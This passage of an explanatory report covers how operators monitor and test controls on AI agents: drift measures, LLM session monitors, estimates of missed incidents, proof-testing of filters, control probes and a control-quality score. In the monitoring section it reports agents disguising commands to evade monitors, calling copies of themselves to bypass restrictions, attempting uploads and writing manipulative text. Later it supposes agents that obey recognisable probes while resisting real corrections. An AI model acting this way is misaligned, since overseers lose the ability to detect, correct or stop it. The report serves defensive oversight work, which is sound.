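RiskGate sets its alarm threshold by simulating 5,000 windows of behaviour from an unchanged agent and choosing a level that only 0.5% of them exceed. The threshold in the paper's example is 0.085 bits, so the loan agent's divergence of 0.236 bits would trigger the alarm. The number of calls also matters, because an unchanged agent would almost never diverge this much by chance over 200 calls but would do so a few times in a hundred over 20 calls.

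If the loan agent's mix of calls changes suddenly, the window of the last 200 calls will at first contain mostly old ones, so the divergence will pass 0.085 bits only after about 112 new calls. At the 500,000 steps a day assumed earlier, with one call per step, that takes about 20 seconds. By then the agent will have sent about 22 letters instead of the usual six or so.

The mix of tools doesn't show what the letters say. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that RiskGate's drift measure cannot detect a change in destinations, amounts or recipients if the agent keeps using the same tools in the same proportions. A baseline also includes anything that was already wrong when the bank recorded it, so if the filter wasn't working then, its failure will look normal.

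But the bank can also use baselines to detect control failures. RiskGate has a second drift measure, which covers the outcomes of the last 300 transactions, and the bank could include its filter's verdicts. If the filter normally blocks 2% of letters, the chance that it would pass 300 in a row while working is $0.98^{300}$, or about 0.2%, so a filter that had stopped blocking letters would trigger the alarm. This would not work for a filter that normally blocks one letter in a hundred days. An alarm wouldn't prove that the filter had failed, but it would give someone a reason to check.

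### RiskGate's rule and its three risks

Marín and Chaudhary build their system around a single rule. RiskGate should allow an action $x$ only if

$$S(x)\ge \hat B(x)+\varepsilon.$$

$S(x)$ is observed capacity, which RiskGate estimates mainly as the probability that the action belongs to the agent's normal behaviour. $\hat B(x)$ is an estimated upper bound on unobserved risk, meaning risk that nobody could detect by examining the action alone, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. If capacity were 0.8 and the margin 0.1, the rule would allow the action at a risk bound of 0.5 and block it at 0.75.

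The estimated risk has three parts:

$$\hat B(x)=U(x)+SB(x)+RG(x).$$

$U$ is uncertainty, the risk that the agent's behaviour has drifted, and RiskGate estimates it with the KL divergence. $SB$ is structural bias, the risk that the system treats some groups of people worse than others. RiskGate estimates this by comparing the share of actions it blocks for each group with the share it blocks for everyone else. $RG$ is the reality gap, the difference between how an action looks alone and what it means in a sequence, which the forbidden patterns are meant to catch.

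The rule is useful for deciding what to measure, but a bank could not calculate it as written. Drift is measured in bits, bias is a difference between two percentages, and a forbidden pattern is either present or absent. The paper doesn't explain how to convert these to a common scale so they can be added together and subtracted from a probability. It describes the rule as a design principle. The software instead compares each risk with its own limit, and exceeding one limit can be enough to block an action. Marín and Chaudhary don't claim that their three terms cover every risk, and they allow for adding others.

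### The Viability Index and its forecast

The Viability Index puts some of these measurements on a common scale. For each of three constraints, RiskGate calculates the remaining distance to the limit:

$$d=\frac{\text{limit}-\text{measured value}}{\text{limit}}.$$

This is 1 when the measured value is zero, 0 at the limit, and negative beyond it. The safety constraint covers drift and the fairness constraint covers bias. The stability constraint covers the algorithm that adjusts RiskGate's own alarm thresholds, so part of the index measures whether the monitoring is working properly. The index is a weighted average,

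$$VI=0.5\,d_{\text{safety}}+0.3\,d_{\text{fairness}}+0.2\,d_{\text{stability}},$$

with each distance limited to the range from −1 to 1. It leaves out forbidden sequences, so in the example of the five transfers it stayed at about 0.91 throughout.

To predict when the index will reach zero, RiskGate fits a straight line to its last 50 values. If the line has a slope of $b$ per operation and is falling, the predicted number of operations left is

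$$t^*=-\frac{VI}{b}.$$

Suppose the index falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.4 over 50 operations. The slope is −0.004, so the index should reach zero after another $0.4/0.004=100$ operations.

The forecast is accurate only if the decline stays steady. Suppose the index still falls from 0.6 to 0.4, but slowly at first, then faster, following $0.6-0.2(n/50)^2$ after $n$ operations. The fitted line has the same slope and still predicts that the index will reach zero after another 100 operations, but it does so after only 37 more. On request, RiskGate can test for this by fitting a curve as well as a line, and it warns the operator if the curve fits much better. Neither fit can predict that an engineer will disconnect a filter at 09:00, because there is no decline beforehand to extrapolate.

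Averaging can make the forecast even less reliable. In Marín and Chaudhary's example, an agent pre-approves loans, and 12% of the applicants belong to a minority group. Over 500 applications, RiskGate's own threshold-setting algorithm gradually increases the share of the minority's applications it blocks from 12% to 38%, while the share for everyone else stays at 12%. A green status light would not reveal this control failure.

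RiskGate's limit for the gap between the groups is 25 percentage points. After 300 applications, the gap is 15.6 points and the index is 0.760. The index is forecast to reach zero after another 1,219 operations, but the gap crosses its limit after only 181.

The paper calls the forecast conservative because it is an upper bound on the time left. For an operator, overestimating the time left is the dangerous direction. In this case, the index would in fact never reach zero. The fairness distance cannot go below −1, so if the other two distances stay where they are, the index can fall no lower than

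$$0.5\times0.960-0.3+0.2\times0.833\approx0.35.$$

An index below 0.3 is one of the triggers that make RiskGate tighten its limits automatically, but a complete failure of fairness would not bring the index that low.

Other parts of RiskGate would respond. It classifies the whole system by its worst constraint, so it would report a violation when the gap crossed 25 points. In the example it acts earlier, at application 300, because the gap has exceeded a separate business target. The paper does not give that target's value, so the early intervention mainly shows the benefit of choosing a low one. The gap would become statistically significant at about application 408, but RiskGate's bias alert also requires a gap of more than 25 points.

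The paper suggests forecasting each constraint separately, which would give the correct figure of 181 here. A bank using the index should also show each of the three distances, because the average can hide a small one. Staff would still need to know when the limits had changed. If drift is 0.04 bits and the limit is 0.08, the safety distance is 0.5. If RiskGate tightens the limit to 0.05, the distance drops to 0.2, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

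### Where the drift figures come from

Marín and Chaudhary have not measured how many failures RiskGate detects, how often it raises false alarms or how long it takes. Their examples apply the equations to assumed inputs. They compare the design on paper with eleven agent failures that Shapira and colleagues documented in a live laboratory, and rate its coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one.

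Marín and Chaudhary argue that an agent without adaptive controls will cross at least one limit within hundreds of operations. Part of their evidence comes from 847 simulated workflows in Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026), which modelled the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models in teams of agents. Rath generated the labels for correct answers from the task specifications. The simulated agents began to drift after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 42% lower in relative terms for drifting systems (50.6%) than for stable ones (87.3%). Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge the simulation, but their conclusion still cites Rath's results as confirmation that agent degradation is "an empirically observed phenomenon".

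The simulation has problems of its own. Rath combines twelve measures into an Agent Stability Index, which compares a rolling window of 50 interactions with a baseline of the first 20. Rath counts drift as beginning when the index falls below 0.85. A quarter of the workflows had drifted by interaction 52, almost as soon as the first window could be full, so the onset figures may depend on the window's length as well as on the agents. Rath also finds that systems with a low index need about three times as many human interventions, but this is partly true by construction because the index includes the intervention rate.

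Real agents may still drift. Rath suggests that old material accumulates in the agent's working text and that early mistakes become part of later inputs, and both are plausible. To schedule its inspections, a bank would do better to record its own agent's behaviour for a few weeks and measure how much it varies than to rely on a figure of 73 interactions.

### A monitor that reads the whole session

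The methods described so far reduce the agent's work to categories and counts. A language model can instead read the session and judge whether the agent did what the user asked. This is especially useful for long tasks. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and a monitor that has the original instructions can catch an agent that has lost track of them. It can also catch an agent that publishes work its user wanted kept internal, as OpenAI's long-running model did.

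In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among the company's most capable models. It read everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. Monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups.

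The monitor flagged agents that had disguised commands to evade monitoring, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. Some had written text intended to manipulate the user. In one such case, an automated script had asked a model for the time hundreds of times, and the model began replying with instructions to delete files. OpenAI considered this extreme confusion rather than a serious attempt at manipulation. It reported no real cases of sabotage or scheming.

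The 99.9% figure applied only to coding agents, not to research workloads like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. The remaining 0.1% may also matter more than its size suggests, because a custom setup that lacks the standard monitoring could lack other standard controls too.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a newer system that works in stages. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. The investigators read the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. OpenAI requires the system for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)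 and all evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, the requirement extends to all use with tools.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps took the full time, the agent could keep running for an hour. In the earlier example where harm takes two hours on average, harm would occur within that hour 39% of the time. The alert target also applies only once the monitoring system detects something, so it does not limit how long a failure can go undetected.

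Customers now get a similar monitor. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that if the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before continuing. If a company's own software calls the model, the task stops. A bank that built its loan agent on Astra would therefore have a second monitor without having to run it. But OpenAI's monitor would not have the bank's policies unless they appeared in the session, and a disconnected letter filter on the bank's side would not look like misbehaviour by the model.

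### Finding out what the monitor missed

The number of sessions a monitor flags does not show how many it should have flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour. The most likely explanation is that Astra behaves better, which OpenAI's other tests support, but a monitor that missed more misbehaviour would also produce fewer flags. This second explanation is worth considering because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

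METR has described several ways a monitor that checks each action can fail, according to The Indian Express. An action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, or reach it and go undetected. A human reviewer may also wrongly clear a correct flag. An operator can compare records to find actions that never reached the monitor, as in the coverage tests described earlier, but the other failures are harder to find because the monitor's log will contain an ordinary verdict.

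OpenAI reported in March that its monitor had flagged everything employees had independently reported, along with cases they had not. This is a weak test of how much the monitor misses, because employees report what they notice, and those incidents are probably the easiest for a monitor to catch. Suppose 60 of 100 incidents are conspicuous and 40 are subtle. If the monitor catches only the conspicuous ones, and employees report ten of those, it has flagged all ten reported incidents but only 60% of the total. Even if the employees' reports were a random sample, ten out of ten would be compatible with a detection rate as low as 74%, because a monitor with that rate would still flag all ten about 5% of the time ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$).

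A second monitor can help. OpenAI runs several over each session, including older models. If one monitor finds $a$ genuine incidents, another finds $b$, and $m$ of these are the same, a standard estimate of the total is

$$\hat N=\frac{ab}{m}.$$

Suppose the first monitor finds 40 incidents, the second finds 30, and both find 24 of the same incidents. The estimated total is 50. Together the monitors have found 46 different incidents, so they have missed about four. This assumes that one monitor is no more likely to miss an incident when the other has missed it. Models from the same company may well miss the same kinds of incidents, in which case their findings overlap more and the estimate of missed incidents is too low.

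People could also read a random sample of the sessions that no monitor flagged. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged sessions contain an incident. In a million unflagged sessions, nearly 10,000 could still contain one. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, they would have to read about 300,000 sessions and recognise every incident in them.

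Another option is to search old records again once new incidents have shown what to look for. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is using AI to search 50 petabytes of data on its agents' past activity, at more than $500,000 a day, and has told over 100 organisations about potential unauthorised activity. Some of those cases may prove harmless, and some may come from work that no monitor covered, so the number does not measure how often OpenAI's monitors fail. But it suggests that live detection left a great deal unexamined.

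### Comparing agents with one another

A company that runs many agents can compare them with each other. If the bank runs 20 copies of its loan agent on similar applications and one sends far more letters than the rest, staff can investigate without knowing how many letters are normal. This works from the first hour, before there is any history. It can miss a change that affects every copy, such as a new version of the model, but a comparison with last week's behaviour would catch that.

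Agents with different jobs need different measures. Three of the measures in Rath's index are how often agents agree, how many messages they need to hand over a task, and how closely each keeps to its role. The index measures the last of these with mutual information, which is how much we learn about the kind of task from knowing which agent did it. If two agents split the work equally, with one checking incomes and the other writing letters, the mutual information is one bit. If each starts doing half of both jobs, it falls to zero, even though the overall mix of tasks hasn't changed.

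Rath's index treats agreement between agents as a sign of stability. That is reasonable for a team that the operator has told to cooperate, but about 700 agents cooperated in the Hugging Face attack, and high agreement among them would have improved their score. Arora went too far in telling The Indian Express that none of those agents looked suspicious individually and that the danger emerged only from the group. Their written reasoning gave a monitor plenty to flag, although no single session would have shown that hundreds of agents were involved.

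A rule against any contact between the agents would have been enough to detect that group without statistics, because they were not expected to exchange any messages. When agents are allowed to talk to each other, the operator needs a record of which ones normally do and how often. Marín and Chaudhary rate RiskGate's coverage of collaboration between agents as low because it examines each agent separately. Comparing agents is even harder when they belong to different companies that do not share their records, such as the bank and the credit bureau.

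## Testing controls in service and scoring the results

A dashboard looks the same when a monitor isn't running as when the agent is behaving well, as the bank's letter filter showed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month case of this. The company has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the unfiltered models and generated about 133 million exchanges.

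*AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) attributes the gap to a setting meant for internal testing. Switching off the classifier's blocking also switched off its log, so traffic that should have triggered an alert left no record for reviewers. Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations. People then read 62 conversations that it had marked as high-risk, excluding those from authorised testers, and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

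Sending one forbidden question a day through the feedback platform would probably have exposed the problem within a day, but sending it through a product where the classifier was running would have missed it. So an operator has to test a control on each route where it is supposed to work, and decide how often to do so.

### Failures that only a test can find

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. A storage tank may have an emergency system that stops it from overflowing. The system might not have to act for years, so a fault could go unnoticed until the tank overflows. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use such a tank to distinguish failures that the equipment detects itself from hidden failures, which last until the next test or emergency. Staff learn of a self-detected failure almost at once, and most of the downtime is repair. A hidden failure causes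 what they call "unknown unavailability", the engineering counterpart of unseen time.

Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$. Staff test the control every $\tau$ days, the test finds every failure, and repairs take no time. The chance that the control is dead $t$ days after a test is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, and the average over the whole interval is

$$\bar q = 1-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda\tau}}{\lambda\tau}\approx\frac{\lambda\tau}{2}.$$

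HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator, gives the approximation on the right and traces it to IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. A failure at a random time falls, on average, in the middle of the interval, so it stays hidden for half of it. These are the results for a control that fails once every 90 days on average:

| Time between tests | Share of time dead (approximation) | Share of time dead (exact) | Chance it is dead just before a test |
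|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16.7% | 15.0% | 28% |
| 7 days | 3.9% | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| 1 day | 0.56% | 0.55% | 1.1% |
| 1 hour | 0.023% | 0.023% | 0.05% |

The approximation is slightly too high for monthly tests because it ignores that a dead control cannot fail again. The last column shows how much an average can hide. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter that reproduces the standard's definitions, describes the risk as a saw-tooth curve that drops after each test and climbs until the next.

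The average is also the $q$ in the earlier formula for effective control strength. A control with a $K$ of 100 has an effective $K$ of about 6 with monthly tests and about 65 with daily tests.

### Where the simple formula is too optimistic

The faster harm arrives, the more often the bank needs to test. If the letter filter fails at a random moment between tests, and harm arrives at rate $h$, the same formula with $h$ in place of $\lambda$ gives the chance of harm before the next test. For an agent that writes an improper letter once every 100 days, daily tests leave a 0.5% chance of harm before the bank finds the failure. If harm takes two hours on average, a daily test nearly always comes too late, and the bank would have to test every 12 minutes to keep the chance of harm below 5%. HSE limits the approximation to safety systems that have to act no more than once a year, whereas an agent's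 filter may have to act several times a day.

Tests also miss failures. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call it "overly optimistic" for many applications to assume that tests reveal every hidden failure, partly because deliberately causing a real upset can be dangerous. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, from a maker of industrial instruments, splits the calculation in two. If the test finds a share $C$ of failures, and the rest stay hidden for a much longer period $T$, then

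$$\bar q\approx\frac{C\lambda\tau}{2}+\frac{(1-C)\lambda T}{2}.$$

Suppose a quick daily test finds 80% of the filter's failures and only a thorough yearly review finds the rest. If we apply the exact formula to both groups of failures, the filter is dead or ineffective about 32% of the time, twice the share with a complete monthly test. If the bank runs both the quick daily test and the complete monthly one, the figure drops to 3.7%. Running the quick test more often would hardly help, because failures it cannot find account for most of the remaining time.

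A second filter adds less protection if the same event can disable both. If two filters are tested daily and each fails independently once in 90 days, both are down 0.004% of the time. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a standard model in which a fixed fraction of failures are shared. If one in ten failures is shared, both filters are down 0.06% of the time, about 14 times as much. Anthropic's setting similarly disabled both the blocking and the log that could have revealed that blocking was off.

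A constant failure rate is the weakest of the assumptions when applied to software. IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic, meaning that a program that fails on a given input will always fail on it. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that statistics still has a role because the inputs may arrive at random. That is right, but an agent's controls are probably more likely to fail on the day of an update than on other days. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, point out that a new model can change an agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring remains calibrated to the old one. The bank should therefore test after every change as well as on a schedule.

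Regular testing is also tedious. For the control in the table, about 89 daily tests would pass for each one that failed, and a team under pressure may decide that the tests are a waste of time. Carlucci and colleagues, who worked from public documents and did not observe a real company, expect teams to remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. Such a rule may be useless, but it may also have stopped working or guard against something rare. Somebody should test it with a problem it is meant to catch before deleting it.

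### What different tests show

Operators have several ways to test a control while the agent is in use.

| Test | What a pass shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat: the control sends a regular signal | Its program is running and its messages arrive | It may be checking nothing |
| An action that must be refused | The control refused that action on that route | Other rules and routes |
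| Replay of a past incident | The control catches a failure that has happened before | New kinds of failure |
| Control probe: a small, harmless instruction to the agent | The agent received the instruction and followed it | It may resist one that conflicts with its task |

The system studied in *When Errors Become Narratives* shows both the value and the limits of a heartbeat. One of its monitoring scripts crashed on malformed text and stayed down for seven days. A separate program waiting for the script's heartbeat could have detected the crash within minutes. In another case, a quirk of the command shell had silently disabled a watchdog's alarm about its own failures. But the system also had 67 checks that ran on empty strings for months, and their heartbeats would have appeared normal. People reading the system's output caught about 70% of its silent failures, even though it had 4,286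 unit tests and 827 governance checks.

A stronger test gives the control an action it must refuse. Toyoda and colleagues have guardscope attempt one action that the loaded policy forbids before it measures anything. The measurement starts only if the control refuses the action and a record of the refusal arrives with the other logs. They added this step because a program can start before it is ready to enforce anything, and actions it failed to block in the meantime would look like gaps in coverage.

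The bank could do the same every hour with a letter that contains an invented customer's income, sent to an address the bank controls in case the filter has stopped working. If the bank had done this from 09:00 on the Monday when an engineer's update disconnected the filter, it would have discovered the failure by 10:00, not after 50 hours. Still, Toyoda and colleagues note that a single denial does not establish that enforcement is effective. A filter with 40 rules needs at least 40 test letters, and more if the agent can send letters by several routes.

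Software updates need a more specific test. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) proposes "canary contracts", which place a test violation only in the part of the software framework that an update has changed. Suppose an update moves the text of each letter to a new field, but the filter still reads the old one. A canary in the new field would expose this. The method checks separately whether the evidence reached the monitor and whether the monitor's verdict led to action. This helps with repairs because an engineer who knows only that a bad letter got through may spend a day adjusting a filter that had correctly flagged it.

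A test can also accompany every request. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system for running agents that uses a language model to judge whether inputs are safe. To check first whether an input can hijack that model, the system puts a fresh random code in the model's instructions. It rejects the input if the code appears in the output or if the model follows instructions planted in the input. When the check breaks down, the system treats the result as inconclusive and carries on, and it notifies the operator only after three breakdowns in a row. The operator will quickly learn of a check that breaks down every time. But if it breaks down one time in ten, three in a row will take about 1,100 requests on average, and about 110 of them will have gone unchecked.

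Replaying an incident tests a control against something that happened in service. OpenAI did this before it restored access to its long-running model. It noted that the model might not repeat its earlier misbehaviour, because the runs are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If a replay produces no alert, someone has to read it to tell whether the safeguard missed something or there was nothing to catch. Feeding the monitor a recording of the original actions would avoid this problem, but would not show how the agent reacts when a control stops it.

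How a replay is scored also matters. One of the actions that OpenAI's safeguards missed was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop. The command timed out before it could run, and OpenAI classed it as low severity. The consequences were slight, but the monitor would presumably have missed the same command if it had worked.

Replaying past incidents is most useful for preventing the same incidents from happening again. *When Errors Become Narratives* reviews 15 incidents and reports that the system's governance checks had prevented none of them but would block 87% from recurring. The operators judged this themselves, without independent reviewers.

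None of these tests shows whether people would notice a failure. To find out, the bank needs to run the exercise suggested earlier, disabling the filter where no letter can reach a customer. Suppose it does this 20 times in a year without warning, and staff notice 15 of the failures within a day. The bank would then estimate that staff notice about 75% of such failures within a day, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 91%. If staff also noticed six real failures within a day that year, the best estimate is that eight occurred. These estimates hold only if the planted failures are as hard to notice as real ones.

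### Probes and recognisable tests

Control probes test the link between people and the agent. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes them for military AI agents, such as groups of surveillance drones. During a mission, the system occasionally sends a trivial correction, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly, and checks that the agent carries it out correctly and promptly. The bank could similarly probe its loan agent by telling it to process one application before another.

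Sahoo expects that an agent becoming resistant will ignore minor corrections before it resists major ones. This is a guess, and the opposite order seems at least as likely. An agent set on finishing a task has no reason to refuse a trivial request, but it may well resist an order to stop. A series of passed probes is therefore good evidence that instructions reach the agent, but weaker evidence that it would obey an important one.

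The evidence is weaker still if the agent can tell a probe from a real instruction. Suppose an agent resists half of the corrections it believes are real but obeys every probe it recognises. If it never recognises a probe, it has a 0.1% chance of passing ten in a row. If it recognises 80% of them, it passes each with probability $0.8+0.2\times0.5=0.9$ and has a 35% chance of passing ten in a row, so ten passes are then little evidence of obedience. Sahoo therefore requires probes to be indistinguishable from routine commands.

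This problem can arise without any intent to deceive. If the bank sends the same test letter every hour, the filter might keep blocking it because one rule happens to match it, even though the rules for real letters have stopped working. Test letters should therefore vary and look like the agent's ordinary work. The bank must then keep a list of them so that its staff don't investigate their own tests, and it must store the list where the agent cannot read it.

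### The Control Quality Score

An operator that runs all these tests will have many results to interpret. Sahoo combines several into a Control Quality Score. An agent may accept corrections in tests before deployment and stop doing so after hours of working with false information, so Sahoo wants to measure control continually. The score is the lowest of six measures, each between 0 and 1:

$$CQS=\min(n_1,n_2,n_3,n_4,n_5,n_6).$$

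Interpretation, $n_1$, is high when agents take instructions to mean what the operator intended. Correction, $n_2$, compares the change in behaviour that a correction produced with the change the operator wanted. If the ratio of the two is $CIR$, then

$$n_2=\min\left(\frac{CIR}{CIR_{\text{target}}},\,1\right).$$

Belief alignment, $n_3$, falls as the agent's confidence in some key assessment moves away from the operator's. The fourth measure comes from an irreversibility budget. Each action has a score from 0, for something an operator can fully undo, to 1, for something permanent. The agent adds these up as it works, and if $I_C$ is the total so far and $I_B$ the budget set by the commander, then

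$$n_4=1-\frac{I_C}{I_B}.$$

Freshness, $n_5$, falls as more time passes since the operator and the agent last confirmed the agent's state. Coherence, $n_6$, is the share of agents in a group that answered the latest probe correctly and are following their orders.

The score determines how much the agents may do. Software outside the agents enforces the limits, so an agent cannot bypass them by reasoning.

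| Score | Level | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Nothing |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | More checkpoints and probes |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Reversible actions only, budget frozen |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | A person authorises each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Predefined behaviour, such as returning to base |

### Checking the drone scenario

Sahoo illustrates the score with eight drones watching a river crossing. At minute 23 an adversary feeds them false sensor data that suggests a valuable target, and three accept it. At minute 28 the commander tells them to disregard it. Two comply, but the third moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. At minute 33 the commander resets that drone's beliefs, and by minute 45 everything is back to normal.

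| Measure | Start | Minute 23 | Minute 28 | Minute 33 | Minute 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | Not given |
| Correction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 | Not given |
| Belief alignment | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 | Not given |
| Budget remaining | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Not given |
| Freshness | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Not given |
| Coherence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not given |
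| **Score** | **0.92** | **0.64** | **0.58** | **0.71** | **0.86** |

The drone scenario is invented, and its numbers come from neither real flights nor a simulation. It can show how the score is supposed to work, but not whether the score would detect anything. The illustration also contains errors.

The correction measure changes scale partway through. At the start, a raw ratio of 0.92 gives a measure of 0.92, which implies a target of 1. At minute 28, a raw ratio of 0.4 gives 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. At minute 33, a raw ratio of 0.88 gives 0.88, which implies a target of 1 again. With a target of 0.6 throughout, the score would have started at 0.95. With a target of 1 throughout, it would have dropped to 0.40 at minute 28, the boundary of the Minimal level, where a person has to authorise every action. Sahoo sets different thresholds for large and moderate corrections, 0.9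 and 0.6, but neither would give a measure of 0.92 for a raw ratio of 0.92.

The recovery at the end is also impossible as described. The irreversibility total only goes up, so with a fixed budget the fourth measure can only go down. That measure was 0.71 at minute 33, and the score is the minimum of the measures, so the score could not have been higher than 0.71 at minute 45. The drones should have stayed at the Elevated level for the rest of the mission. A score of 0.86 would require the commander to have renewed the budget, which Sahoo's framework allows but the scenario does not mention.

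Coherence should have fallen at minute 28, because one of the eight drones was not following its orders. By Sahoo's definition, coherence was then at most 7/8, or 0.875, not 1. The error doesn't change the score, but it means that a measure intended to detect disobedience missed the only disobedient drone.

At minute 28 belief alignment alone set the score at 0.58, and the score would have been the same if the third drone had obeyed perfectly. Sahoo is therefore wrong to claim that the minimum reflected the combined effect of two worsening measures.

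A more basic problem is that 0.6 on one measure does not mean the same as 0.6 on another. Each drone has a budget of 5.0 and is supposed to pause for human authorisation when the budget runs out. But once it has used more than 2.0, the fourth measure is below 0.6 and the drone may take only reversible actions. If it somehow went on to use more than 4.0, it would enter the safe state, so it would never reach the pause at 5.0. A drone could therefore lose most of its freedom to act after using, as planned, less than half of the budget its commander allowed.

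### The case for and against one score

A minimum is still better than an average here. The average of the six measures was 0.87 at minute 23 and 0.78 at minute 28. If the levels had been based on the average, the drones would have stayed at Normal after the false data arrived and would never have reached Restricted. The Viability Index described earlier has the same weakness, because its average can hide the complete failure of one constraint. A single score with fixed levels also spares people from having to decide during an emergency how worried to be. Sahoo argues, reasonably, that it is more useful to ask how good control is right now than to ask whether a system has "meaningful human control", a question nobody can answer with a yes or no.

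However, a minimum covers only what somebody has chosen to measure. If the bank includes its monitor and its off switch but forgets the letter filter, the filter can be broken for a year without affecting the score. Leaving out a measure can never lower a minimum, so a manager can improve the score by dropping the worst one. Adding measures tends to lower the score even when nothing is wrong, which makes an operator that measures its controls thoroughly look worse than one that does not. Suppose each measure is really 0.9, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05. The score then falls below 0.8 by chance about 13% of the time with six measures and 37% of the time with twenty.

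The people who depend on the score can also change its inputs. In the drone scenario, doubling the irreversibility budget after minute 33 would raise the fourth measure from 0.71 to about 0.86, even if the drones had done nothing differently. Belief alignment depends on the agent honestly reporting its confidence. And if the program that calculates a measure crashes and leaves its last value on the screen, the score will not reveal the crash. Sahoo handles this for missed checkpoints by automatically reducing what an agent may do. The bank should apply the same rule to every measure and treat an old value as a failed one.

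An adversary can also exploit the score, an attack Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". An enemy who cannot shoot down the drones may be able to make them look badly controlled, so that their own safeguards stop them. This is easier because the score is the lowest of six measures, so the enemy needs to lower only one. In the scenario, false sensor data led to five minutes of restricted operation, which was a success if the enemy wanted the drones out of action for that long. Someone could do the same to the bank by uploading documents that set off its controls until loan processing stopped.

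Sahoo suggests varying the thresholds at random within approved ranges, keeping their values secret, and including such attacks in tests before deployment. The tests are the most useful of these. Random or secret thresholds would hinder an attacker who tries to lower a measure just enough, but not one who can lower it a lot. If the threshold varies between 0.55 and 0.65, pushing a measure down to 0.5 works every time. Secret thresholds also make it harder for the operator's own staff to predict what their system will do. None of the three helps with a control that nobody measures. Sahoo acknowledges that the six measures still need calibration against real systems, and that the monitoring might overload the people doing it.

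The bank could keep the idea of the weakest control but replace the six scales with one, the chance that each control has failed. For a control with failure rate $\lambda$ per day whose last complete test was $t$ days ago, this is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. Suppose the filter, the monitor and the off switch each fail once in 90 days on average. The bank tested the filter an hour ago, the monitor yesterday and the off switch a month ago. The chances that they have failed are 0.05%, 1.1% and 28%, so the off switch needs testing today. The failure rates will be rough guesses at first, but anyone can check the test dates and see which controls have never been tested.

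## From an alert to an intervention

Suppose the bank tested its monitor this morning and knows that it works. At 10:00 the loan agent starts mixing up applicants' details in its letters. The monitor raises an alert, but the alert doesn't stop the agent. It waits in a queue until a reviewer opens it. She reads the session and decides whether the problem is real. If she isn't authorized to suspend the agent, she has to find someone who is.

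| Step | Time taken | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the session and raises an alert | 1 minute | 10:01 |
| The alert waits for a reviewer | 25 minutes | 10:26 |
| The reviewer reads the session | 5 minutes | 10:31 |
| A manager decides to suspend the agent | 15 minutes | 10:46 |
| The harness stops the agent | 2 minutes | 10:48 |

If harm takes two hours on average, it has a 33% chance of occurring within those 48 minutes. A faster monitor would hardly help, because detection took only one minute. Letting the reviewer suspend the agent herself would save 15 minutes and lower the chance of harm to 24%.

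The wait in the queue is the longest step and can easily get longer. Suppose a reviewer can handle $\mu$ alerts an hour, and $\lambda$ arrive. If arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average wait is

$$W=\frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu-\lambda)}.$$

With $\mu=12$, the wait is 25 minutes when $\lambda=10$ and 1 hour 55 minutes when $\lambda=11.5$. An update that made the monitor raise 15% more alerts would therefore make real alerts wait more than four times as long. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents work together, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking the age of the queue. When the load exceeds the maximum, the operator should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

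### Most alerts are false

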